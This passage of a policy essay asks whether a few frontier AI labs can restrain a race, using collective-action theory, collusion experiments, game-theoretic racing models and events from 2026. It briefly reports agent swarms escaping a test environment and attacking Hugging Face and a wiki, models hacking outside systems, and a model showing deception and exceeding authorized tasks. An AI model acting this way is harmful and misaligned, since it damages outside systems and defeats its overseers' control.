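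It therefore makes sense to classify development and adoption separately. Jedlička cites Roland's *War and Technology* for the idea that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People make choices both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. Those who want to adopt it may also pay others to develop it, much as customers pay AI labs. The few developers who supply AI might create a Type-2a vulnerability, while the many companies and individuals who adopt it might create a Type-2b one.

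This arrangement could also arise outside AI. Bostrom suggests a variant of "worse global warming" based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and are also powerful greenhouse gases. He imagines that they had been useful on a far larger scale and had severe, delayed effects on the climate. A few chemical companies would have made them and vast numbers of people would have used them, so both groups would have contributed to the same harm. With AI, however, the two levels may involve different harms, a disastrous launch and a slow loss of influence, and avoiding one wouldn't remove the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misaligned takeover and gradual takeover as separate risks for this reason, and note that such risks could arise long after someone builds the first AGI.

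The developers would also strongly influence adoption. If three labs each served a third of 4 billion users, one lab's decision on whether its assistant asks before acting would affect more than 1.3 billion people. That lab would not be an insignificant actor in a Type-2b vulnerability, even though each user could be.

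## Testing whether a few large actors need a category of their own

A few-actor category would cover a small number of actors who each contribute substantially and respond to one another. The best argument for it is that such actors can watch each other, so a promise, a threat or a good example from one could change what all the others do. If one of five serious AI labs released a model early, the other four would know the same day and might hurry their own. A driver, by contrast, can't follow the choices of a billion other drivers, and none of them would notice if that driver sold the car.

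The category would also fill a gap, because Bostrom has no clear label for a few actors who could devastate civilization only through their combined actions. Whether the category is worth adding depends partly on whether people behave differently in small groups than in large ones.

### Olson's groups

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it, because each of them can enjoy the result without helping to pay for it. He expected the outcome to depend on the kind of group:

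- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the common good to pay for all of it alone. A company that owns most of the ships using a harbour might build a lighthouse even if nobody else contributes.
- In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to pay alone, but the members are few enough to notice whether each of them is contributing. Such a group may or may not get what it wants, and it needs some coordination to succeed.
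- In a latent group, there are so many members that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone else, so nobody reacts to it. Olson expected these groups to fail unless somebody compelled the members or rewarded them individually for contributing.

According to Olson, a member of a group acts alone only when its own share of the benefit is greater than the whole cost. If the group gains V, the member's fraction of that gain is F and the cost is C, the condition is F × V > C.

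Suppose that a member who exercises restraint gives up 1 unit and produces 2 units of benefit, which all members share equally. In a group of five, that member gets back 0.4 units, a net loss of 0.6. In a group of a billion, the member gets back two billionths of a unit. Nobody would exercise restraint alone in either group. If the benefit were 10 units, a member of the group of five would get back 2 and would act alone, which makes the group privileged. A member of the larger group would still get back almost nothing.

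With a benefit of 2 units, the five form an intermediate group. If all of them hold back, each receives 2 and gives up 1, for a net gain of 1. If one stops holding back, the net gain of the other four falls to 0.6, which they would notice. In a group of a billion people, one person stopping would lower everyone else's net gain from 1 to 0.999999998.

### Schelling's smallest coalition

Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied similar choices in a 1973 article, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. A hockey player may see a little better without a helmet, so each player has a reason to go without one, even if all would prefer a rule requiring helmets. Schelling used k for the smallest number of people who, by restraining themselves, would be better off than if nobody did, even though the rest carried on as before.

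In the example above, k members who hold back each give up 1 unit and receive 2k/n, where n is the size of the group, so they gain if k is more than half of n. That takes three members out of five, or 500,000,001 out of a billion. The proportions are similar, but three companies could agree on terms at one meeting.

A small coalition can also deter its members from leaving. Each of the three members nets 0.2. If one left and the other two continued, the one who left would get 0.8 without contributing. But the other two would each lose 0.2, so they would probably stop as well, and all three would get nothing. A member who expects this has a reason to stay. In the coalition of 500,000,001, each member nets only two billionths of a unit, and nobody could notice a single departure or respond to it.

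### How much of a catastrophe a lab's owners bear

In these examples the group that bears the cost also receives all of the benefit, whereas a lab's risk externality falls mostly on outsiders.

Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and a catastrophe halves it for ten years, which is about Bostrom's economic threshold. The loss is $500 trillion. Suppose also that there are five labs, each worth $1 trillion, and that the catastrophe would wipe out all of that value. If one lab slows down and reduces the risk by one percentage point, the world's expected gain is $5 trillion, but the lab's owners expect to gain only $10 billion, or 1/500 of that. If slowing down costs the lab $60 billion, its owners have an expected net loss of $50 billion, even though the world's expected gain is more than 80 times the cost.

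A larger coalition does not necessarily solve the problem. If all five labs slowed down and each reduced the risk by one point, each lab's owners would gain $50 billion, which is still less than $60 billion. A coalition would need at least seven labs to gain, and there are only five. Although the labs are a small group, the people who would benefit from their restraint are a latent group of 8 billion.

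Having only a few labs can also reduce the cost of restraint. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but it keeps those customers if all five labs slow down together. If $50 billion of the $60 billion came from customers lost to rivals, a joint slowdown would cost each lab only $10 billion and save it $50 billion in expected losses. Including the value that the owners place on their own and other people's lives would strengthen the case for slowing down.

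Each lab would still be tempted to let the other four slow down while it took their customers. Each would therefore have to make its restraint depend on seeing the others hold back too. Olson's privileged groups, by contrast, act because one member benefits from acting whatever the others do.

### Where "few" ends

A few-actor category needs an upper limit, and theory doesn't provide an obvious one. In a contest model associated with the economist Gordon Tullock, n contestants spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the prize is worth V, a contestant who spends x while the others spend y in total expects to gain V × x/(x + y) − x. This is highest when V × y/(x + y)² = 1. If all contestants are alike, y is (n − 1)x, so each spends (n − 1)/n² of the prize's value and together they spend (n − 1)/n of it.

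| Contestants | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 80% | 4% |
| 9 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |

Five contestants in a race already spend most of the prize's value between them. Going from two contestants to five raises total spending by 30 percentage points of that value, while going from five to a billion adds only 20. Five contestants also have a lot to gain from an agreement. If they all halved their spending, their chances of winning would stay the same and each would net 12 per cent of the prize instead of 4. But total spending rises smoothly with the number of contestants, so no threshold separates a few from many.

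Experiments with human participants give a more definite answer. Most concern oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn most as a group if they all limit output, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Firms collude tacitly if they limit output without discussing it.

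In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms in a common design. They found some collusion between two firms. Three firms tended to produce about the Nash equilibrium amount. Groups of four or five firms never colluded, and typically produced at least that much.

*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) tested whether larger groups learn restraint when given more time. It ran six markets with two firms and six with four, each for 1,200 rounds of four seconds. In both sizes of market, joint profit was highest at a total output of 49.5 units. Over the last 400 rounds, the pairs produced about 59 units on average, below the equilibrium of 66, and three of the six pairs sustained full collusion. The groups of four produced about 89 units, above their equilibrium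 of 79. Only one of these groups came close to full collusion, around round 800, and it didn't last. Six markets of each size is a small sample, but an earlier experiment of the same length had found growing collusion among three firms as well as two, so the limit for collusion again seemed to lie between three and four firms.

A larger body of evidence supports a gradual decline. In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined a meta-analysis with two new experiments with 368 participants, and found that tacit collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. Davies and Olczak (2008) found a similar pattern in the European Commission's merger decisions, where the Commission appeared to worry about tacit collusion only when two fairly equal firms would dominate a market.

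### Numbers or incentives

Adding a firm to a Cournot market also changes what each firm can gain by colluding or cheating, so these results don't show that the number of firms is the cause. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (Hanaki and Masiliūnas, 2021) separated the number of firms from the incentive to collude, measured as a firm's gain from collusion divided by the further gain it could make by cheating. In a standard market this ratio was 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four, so the pairs had more reason to collude. The study also tested markets with payoffs adjusted to keep the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms. The number of firms had its usual effect in the standard markets, but it had no effect on average output or profit in the adjusted ones.

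A later experiment also held the main incentives constant and reached the opposite conclusion. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, a lone defector and a lone cooperator were the same for every group size. Participants cooperated 57 per cent of the time in pairs but only 13 per cent in groups of nine. In groups of four or more, the members hardly ever all cooperated at once. Only pairs and groups of three cooperated more as they gained experience.

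Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the other players will do. If a player starts by cooperating but stops for good once anyone defects, cooperation will last only if everyone else cooperates too. If each of the others is equally likely to follow the same strategy or to defect from the start, the chance of this is 1 in 2 for a pair, 1 in 16 for a group of five and 1 in 256 for a group of nine. In their basic version of the game, cooperating is then the better bet only if the chance of another round is above 67 per cent for a pair, 94 per cent for five players and 99.6 per cent for nine. If the player were certain that everyone else would start by cooperating, 50 per cent would be enough for any group size.

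The two experiments may have produced different results because their designs differed. Hanaki and Masiliūnas ran their game for a fixed 20 rounds, so players knew when it would end, and purely selfish players would have had no reason to collude at any group size. They also compared only two to four firms. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's games ended at random, which is more like an AI race, since no lab knows when the race will end.

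In other respects, cooperating was easier in their main experiment than it would be in an AI race. Participants could only cooperate or defect, whereas a lab can cut its safety testing by any amount. When Martínez-Martínez and Normann let participants choose intermediate levels of cooperation, cooperation fell sharply. Small cuts may be hard to punish, and a rival can answer each with a slightly larger one.

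However, participants in groups of three or more could tell how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, whereas everyone would know which lab had released a model early. Labs can also talk to one another. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that communication raised profits for any number of firms. Medium-sized markets gained the most, since pairs can often collude without talking and large groups may struggle to collude even if they talk.

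These experiments involved small sums of money and no danger to anyone, so they can't show how many labs could restrain themselves when billions of dollars and many lives are at stake. Still, they suggest that restraint without communication becomes rare at about four actors, and that communication can allow larger groups to restrain themselves. The race in late 2026 has between three and nine developers, so it could be on either side of that limit. If the few-actor category covered only groups small enough to restrain themselves, the race might not belong in it. A broader category, covering any group whose members respond to one another, would include groups of four that respond mainly by competing harder.

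### Whether Type-2a already covers the case

The main argument against a new category is that Type-2a already covers a few actors who respond to one another ("safe first strike"), accidental harm (Castle Bravissimo), and joint harm (the murderous regimes in note 48).

A new type would be worth the extra complexity only if it led to different remedies. Bostrom writes that Type-2a vulnerabilities call for a robust ability to coordinate globally on matters where states' actions have extremely large effects on others. In another note, he doubts that appeals for voluntary caution would do much when people gain profit or prestige while creating a risk for the whole world, and he thinks the solution may require stronger global governance. The same reasoning applies to a lab whether its system could cause the disaster alone or only together with other labs' systems.

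One important practical difference is how many labs can stay outside an agreement without undermining it. If each of five labs has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing devastation alone, an agreement among three of them still leaves a risk of about 4 per cent from the other two, and even one holdout would be a serious problem. If devastation instead requires dangerous systems from at least three labs, the same agreement eliminates the risk, because only two labs remain outside it.

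This is a good reason to record whether the harm is joint, but not a strong reason to add a new type. The difference comes from the sufficiency test, not from the number of labs or their ability to watch one another. In both cases a government or an international body would have to monitor a few known companies. Calling the joint case a subtype of Type-2a would preserve the distinction and fit Bostrom's description of the regimes as a special case. A separate few-actor category would be justified if joint harm turned out to be the main danger from AI and agreements that left out several labs proved to be enough.

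### Conditions instead of types

Another option is to stop adding types and describe each problem by its features. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, does this with five conditions that turn a conflict between individual and collective interests into what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. At least two independent actors make their own decisions.
2. Each can either hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
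3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Some serious obstacle, such as the lack of a world government, prevents enforcement.

Dasdan rates each of five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), and takes the geometric mean of the ratings to get a Tragedy Index. The governance of transformative AI scores 3,981. Climate change and the nuclear rivalry between states each score 1,000.

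Nuclear rivalry, the model for Type-2a, and climate change, the model for Type-2b, receive the same score because nuclear rivalry has fewer actors but higher ratings on other conditions. None of the index's five conditions measures whether one actor could cause the disaster alone. The index is meant to compare how hard it is to coordinate, so it can supplement Bostrom's types but can't replace them.

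Dasdan's scale treats the number of actors as a matter of degree, which suits the evidence better than a fixed boundary between few and many. He rates AI "high" on this condition because he counts universities, countries and open-source communities as well as labs. If only the three to nine frontier developers counted, the rating would be "low", the level he uses for a few actors with stable identities. AI's index would then fall from 3,981 to about 1,585, which is still above the nuclear score. The exact figures mean little, because Dasdan describes the powers of ten as somewhat arbitrary, but on his scale having few actors reduces the difficulty of coordination without removing it.

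The third condition is more doubtful. Dasdan thinks bank runs satisfy it, but people join a run because they expect others to, and a depositor who was sure that everyone else would leave their money in the bank would have little reason to withdraw. If labs are in the same position, each would slow down once it was confident that the others would too, so evidence about what rivals are doing could be enough to change its decision. If racing is the better choice for a lab whatever the others do, as Dasdan assumes, such evidence would help only if the labs could also punish a rival that broke a promise to slow down.

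## Judging whether a few labs can restrain themselves together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange to suggest that each lab would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. Labs in that position mainly need assurance that the others will slow down too. A handful of companies that watch each other closely ought to be able to provide it, and their leaders had a chance to try later that year.

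### Warnings from inside the labs

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the danger that AI might soon automate AI research. It says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. The signatories, who included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement did not call for a slowdown or commit any company to anything.

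OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), went further on September 6 in *An Alien Mind*, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. One reason he gave was that OpenAI checks its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and this method was becoming less reliable. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

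In the same essay, Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, but says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He also thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this reasoning circular. The defence argument is still a reason for labs to disagree about how much to slow down, even if they all accept that the danger is real.

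OpenAI had already slowed down a little on its own. Weeks earlier, a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Kahn reports that the company paused some training of its latest models in response. Some years before, *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had proposed a scheme in which the other labs would also pause related work if one lab discovered dangerous capabilities.

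The US government objected before the labs had proposed anything specific. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

### Nine hours of agreement

Four days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, though $500 billion is only a thousandth of the $500 trillion loss used earlier to illustrate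 Bostrom's economic threshold. Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

By "pacing" he didn't mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

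1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

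Anthropic committed itself to the first step only, whatever its rivals did. The other two require somebody else's agreement.

The leaders of three rival labs answered the same day, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records when each replied. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes more of the reply from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

| Eastern time, September 12 | Leader | Position | Specific commitment |
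|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Labs must slow the growth of AI's capabilities | Outside evaluators with employee-like access |
| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agrees that the frontier needs pacing | The same kind of evaluators |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is right, but the details need work | None |

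Four bitter competitors had agreed in public within nine hours, which a billion drivers could not do. This is evidence that communication is easier when there are few actors. However, the four agreed only on a direction. None of them named a speed, a starting date or a penalty, and only two promised to do anything specific. The group did not include Meta, the other large American developer, or any Chinese lab.

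The small number of labs may not be the only reason they agreed so fast. Congress was under growing pressure to act, and Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the labs were responding partly to the government and not only to one another.

Some critics suspected self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position suits the leader best. That explains Amodei's proposal better than it explains why three companies that were behind, or at least not clearly ahead, endorsed it. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI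 and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the proposal was a bid for rules that favoured the two companies.

### An agreement that may be illegal

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google in a federal court in California. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow progress, which makes a subscription less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their main evidence is the exchange of September 12, and they also cite the employees' statement from July as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

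The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement. Their lawyer argues that such agreements would make AI more dangerous by leaving safety to profit-seeking companies. The plaintiffs don't object to a lab deciding on its own to slow down, or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, but companies that merely behave alike do not break it. The plaintiffs would therefore need to show that the essay and the replies formed an agreement. The replies are too vague to be strong evidence of one, and the same vagueness makes them a weak safety measure. A precise agreement, with speed limits and penalties, would restrain the labs better but expose them to more legal risk. In the oligopoly experiments, groups of more than three firms seldom held back unless they could talk, and antitrust courts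 are most suspicious of firms that discuss how much to hold back.

Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Both could be right, since they may have had different steps in mind. A lab can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, but a common limit on speed is almost by definition an agreement among competitors.

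Political support for joint restraint looked weak. AsiaOne reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. President Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a conspiracy, and announced on September 19 that he would set up a task force and appoint an "AI czar".

Amodei also describes a way for labs to influence one another without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his follow-up essay from November, Amodei (2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up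 the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but thinks Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race for both safety and superintelligence. Competition for staff can spread a practice that requires a lab to give up little. It's much less likely to spread a slowdown, because a lab that keeps going while a rival slows down can gain customers.

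### The accord and the models that followed

The labs came closest to a formal agreement on September 29, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI (SpaceX's AI division) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". The document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with room for later federal legislation.

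The accord added Meta, which had been missing two weeks earlier, bringing the group from four labs to five. It endorsed something close to Amodei's first step, but the request was smaller than before. Basu sums up its message as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing, which is nearly the opposite of a common limit on speed. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only a start.

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI must have lost something by giving up a product in the middle of a race, but it did so because the model failed its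 own tests, and a company acting entirely alone might have done the same. The decision therefore shows restraint by one lab without showing that the labs restrained each other.

The delay was also short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release on September 3. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. That may well be true, since an October release would have made the gap even shorter. Anthropic and Google also gave competitors little time to get ahead, since both had clearly stronger models in November than in late October, based on the index scores given earlier.

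Two months of public agreement produced no slowdown that an outsider could see. This doesn't prove that the labs ignored what they had said in September, since they had probably begun work on the November models before then, and nobody knows how good those models would have been without the episode.

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so it had kept the one promise that depended on nobody else. For the promises that depended on others, Amodei proposed legislation to limit the speed of self-improvement and pace frontier development. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures in the same direction as first steps that it hoped to formalize over time.

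### How trust and transparency affect a slowdown

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that a lab is more likely to cooperate on safety if it is confident that others will, if everyone gains a lot from cooperation and loses a lot without it, if it would lose little by being the only one to cooperate, and if it would gain little by exploiting a cooperative rival. The Hugging Face attack in 2026 made the shared loss from failing to cooperate more vivid, but it did not reduce what a lab could gain by carrying on while its rivals waited.

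*Racing to Ruin* turns several of these conditions into a model. Two firms develop a technology at the same constant speed, and each can stop at any time but can never restart. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The rate at which disaster strikes depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and neither firm earns anything after a disaster. Only developing the technology is dangerous, not using it, so if both firms stop, they keep their profits and face no further risk. Withholding a finished AI system from the public would not undo the risk its developer took by building it.

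A little more development would raise a firm's profits by some percentage if its rival stood still, but it would also add to the risk of losing everything. As long as the percentage gain is larger than the added risk, the firm wants to continue even if its rival stops, so no amount of trust would lead the firms to stop. Once the added risk is larger, each firm would rather stop, provided that the other stops too.

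Suppose that two firms are level, that either could raise its profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year by moving ahead, and that the annual risk of disaster starts at zero and rises by 2 percentage points a year. The two rates are equal after ten years. If each firm instantly sees whether the other has stopped, neither continues beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because moving ahead is no longer worth the risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

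Even so, the chance of a disaster during those ten years is about 63 per cent in the example. Perfect transparency guarantees only that the firms stop by the point where stopping is in their joint interest, and they may still go that far. The firms also ignore the harm a disaster would do to everybody else, so the public would have wanted them to stop much earlier.

The outcome can be much worse if a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. When news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would be left behind for a long time before its rival responded. When news is fast enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, how far they go past the latest stopping point under perfect transparency is, on average, at most proportional to the average delay, so halving the average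 delay halves that limit.

Trust matters because a firm can't be sure that its rival is rational. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an irrational rival is a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever happens. A lab with sane leaders could behave the same way if they believed that the danger was imaginary.

A simplified example with invented payoffs shows how the level of trust can matter. Suppose racing on is worth 4 to a lab whatever its rival does. If both labs stop at once, each gets 10. A lab that stops first gets 7 if its rival follows after a delay and 1 if its rival never follows. Let p be the probability that the rival is rational.

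- If p is below 1/3, stopping is a bad bet even for a lab that expects any rational rival to stop at the same moment, because 10p + (1 − p) is less than 4. Both labs race.
- If p is between 1/3 and 1/2, stopping beats racing on for a lab that expects a rational rival to stop at once, but not for a lab that expects to have to go first. Either outcome can sustain itself.
- If p is above 1/2, going first is worth more than racing on, because 7p + (1 − p) is more than 4. Two rational labs have a way out of the race even if both are still racing.

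The paper finds the same three zones. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so doubling those odds cuts the chance to about a quarter.

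Better information does not always help firms stop racing. At intermediate trust, when news travels faster, a firm may lose little by racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If both firms do this, an agreement to stop immediately fails. Still faster news makes the agreement possible again. In *Import AI 468*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who signed the July statement, reads the paper as a case for tools that verify what companies report, much as inspectors do in nuclear arms control.

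Real labs can slow down without stopping, and they can restart after they stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, allows for this by letting two firms choose their speed as they go. If the firms agree to advance only as fast as safety research, at a fraction g of full speed, a firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the time the other firm takes to detect the change. With a safe speed of one half, the cheat gains three months of full-speed progress if detection takes six months, and about two weeks if it takes one month. If the delay is short enough, the fear of starting a race can be enough to keep both firms to the agreement, but racing together remains an equilibrium however short the delay is.

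Embedded evaluators are one way to shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR, which Amodei also names, as an example. This makes Amodei's first step more important than it seems, because a limit on speed does little if nobody can check whether labs are keeping to it. Embedding evaluators only works if they tell the other labs what they find. A team that reports privately to a lab's own managers could make that lab safer without reassuring its rivals.

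Events in September gave those rivals some reasons for doubt. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident in which a different swarm of its agents took over a page of a German wiki. On the day of the White House accord, Basu writes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in early September, said that neither company was acting responsibly. Altman postponed OpenAI's public offering until the company could make safety decisions with confidence, but it was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Nobody can turn this evidence into a value for p, but it makes the highest zone of trust hard to take for granted.

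### Developers outside the agreement

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that only the most advanced technology is dangerous. On that assumption, a slowdown among the leaders can protect the world only until someone else catches up. Amodei accepts this limit. Berkowitz quotes his warning that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

If the American labs would take 12 months at full speed to reach a dangerous level of capability, and the best Chinese lab is 6 months behind, the American labs could slow to two thirds of full speed, gain six months, and arrive at the same time as the Chinese lab. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but at least one Chinese developer, Moonshot, appears to be within about a year of the frontier. With a lead that short, an agreement among American labs would probably gain less time than he wants, unless export controls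 lengthened the lead or China slowed down too. This estimate could be too low, because followers that learn from the leaders' models would also slow down when the leaders did.

Bessent's objection is partly a prediction about China that could be wrong. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet bent on a race to superintelligence. The two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, described earlier, helps show what would follow if the prediction were wrong. In its "Trust" situation, where the states race only because they fear each other, credible evidence of Chinese restraint could change American policy. In "Preemption", reassurance alone would achieve nothing. The argument that "the Chinese won't pause" fits "Trust", while the claim that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead sounds more like "Preemption".

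The US and Chinese governments have made a small start. In his November essay, Amodei applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other's labs were moving, which each would need to know before agreeing to slow down.

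## Choosing remedies once the race is classified

Bostrom considers four ways to keep a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe. But he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones for every type of vulnerability. How much the other remedies can achieve depends on who the actors are and what a single actor can do.

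### What Bostrom prescribes for each type

For Type-2a, where the actors are mostly states, Bostrom's main remedy is global governance. In "safe first strike", a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to prevent rebuilding. It could also keep an arsenal in case a state cheated. Better policing inside each country wouldn't solve the problem, because the state itself is the danger. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. However, better surveillance could make arms treaties easier to verify.

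More peaceful leaders would also help. Bostrom thinks the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Caution by only one side helps less, because the other side may still strike.

For Type-2b vulnerabilities, Bostrom relies more on ordinary law enforcement. In his global warming example, greenhouse gases take time to build up, so governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it's tolerable if a few escape punishment. Intensive surveillance is unnecessary unless the harmful behaviour is very hard to observe. Global governance still matters because some states may let others bear the cost of cutting emissions.

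The table below compares these remedies. Bostrom didn't consider a few-actor category, so the last column extends his reasoning to a small group whose members could cause devastation only together.

| Remedy | Type-2a | Type-2b | Few-actor category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor's caution | May not help much | Does basically nothing | Helps if rivals respond, or if too few dangerous systems remain to combine |
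| Changing a few leaders' preferences | Very helpful, but difficult | Almost no effect | Very helpful, but difficult |
| Surveillance | Doubtful within a state, useful for checking treaties | Usually unnecessary | Useful for watching the few actors |
| Penalties afterwards | Too late if one act causes devastation | Enough, even if a few cheats escape | Enough only while the harm is still building up |
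| Global governance | Essential | Needed if some states would free-ride | Needed if the actors answer to different states |

### How the Type-2b label could mislead

Persuading one lab to be careful can be worthwhile, because one of five equally risky labs accounts for about a fifth of the danger, as the removal test showed. Anyone who thought the race was Type-2b would see as little point in persuading one lab as in persuading one driver to stay at home.

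Even a lab that can only delay a dangerous system may do a lot of good. Bostrom argues in a note that a developer nearly always affects when a technology arrives, even if somebody else would build it anyway, as developers often say. A developer with no effect at all, he adds, is wasting its money. Suppose a new system has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing devastation each month until researchers finish a defence against it, and the date of the defence is fixed. If devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, delaying the system by one month prevents about 6 million expected deaths.

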